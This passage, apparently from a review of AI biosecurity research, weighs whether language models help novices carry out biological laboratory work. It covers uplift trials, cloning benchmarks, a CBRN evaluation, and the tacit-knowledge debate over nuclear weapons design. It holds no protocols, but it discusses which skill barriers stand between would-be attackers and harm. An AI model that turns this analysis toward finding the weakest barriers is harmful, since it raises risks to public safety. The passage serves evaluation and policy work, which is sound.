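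In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the laboratory notebooks and found that novices had failed partly because of mistakes in planning, and not just from any lack of manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do on a computer, and then join them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them succeeded at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

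Much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore the result of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The trial's null result is therefore a poor guide to current models. But the trial also gives some support to the safety proposal of removing specifics, because wrong specifics were enough to stop about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials.

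Hands-on know-how mattered in a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though its effect was hard to measure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten employees with no laboratory experience attempt a routine three-day procedure. Three of the five who used an AI model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who worked without one. The groups were too small to separate skill from luck, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. One model could describe roughly how laboratory equipment works but got details of the specific machines wrong. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that it kept instructing people to press a red button that the machines didn't have.

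Newer models still struggle to plan laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing DNA experiments, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a sound protocol in 27% of attempts. Failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Most often, the model had omitted a check that an experienced biologist would make routinely. With ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra still left 14 unsolved. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, it would have left about two. Retrying helps much less than this calculation suggests because the model keeps failing on the same tasks. An expert also has to pick out the sound protocol from the attempts.

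Uplift in written plans also varies by subject. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model. Of the four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), only the radiological one showed enough improvement with model use to meet the study's criteria, and biology showed the least. Amazon, which ran the study, then changed the model until its uplift no longer met the criteria. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions of what would have happened.

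### How long know-how takes to learn

Know-how that people find hard to put into words is called tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty:

| Laboratory skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
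| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or a larger scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They think that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simpler routes to harm need only the upper rows. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed to keep cells alive, which its designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But participants did much worse on the later tasks, and they had a ready-made laboratory and did not have to obtain anything themselves.

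A language model can help with some of these skills more than others. Jia and colleagues distinguish judgement that experts could write down but usually don't from muscle memory, which is hard to convey in any form. A model may pick up such judgement from forum posts and troubleshooting guides. It can't pass on muscle memory, though machines may reduce the need for it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that model-written scripts for a laboratory robot, corrected after one error message, worked in three out of three assemblies. The users who gain most may be experts in a neighbouring field rather than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that such experts could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, and they would already have the manual skills.

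### Two lessons from nuclear weapons

The argument over facts and know-how is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether a country with no weapons programme could design a nuclear bomb from public information. For the Nth Country Experiment, it hired three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, who worked two at a time using only unclassified sources. In less than three years, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. The result suggests that general skill and public information were enough to design a bomb, and that keeping the details secret had protected little.

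The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued, from interviews with weapons designers and the history of several countries' programmes, that designing and building nuclear weapons depends on judgement people acquire by working alongside experienced colleagues. The Soviet and British programmes both had detailed knowledge of the American design, yet each still needed years of work to produce a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped practising and trained no successors, the ability could be partly lost even if the documents survived. Producing the nuclear material also took years, however, so the delays are not clear evidence that a lack of such judgement held the programmes back.

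The two cases lead to different conclusions mostly because they involve different tasks. The Livermore physicists had to produce a design on paper that would convince experts, and a physicist can derive much of that from general principles. They never had to make a component, find out why it had failed and make it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about weapons that had to work. A language model's output is like the physicists' design, so a test that stops at a written plan may show that a model has the schema and many of the specifics but reveal little about whether anyone could carry out the plan.

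The physicists also had help that a lone novice would lack. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. This gave them some of the quick, reliable feedback that makes software easy to attack. If models learn to predict the results of physical experiments accurately, they could give anyone the same feedback, and a lack of facts would then limit laboratory tasks less than it does now.
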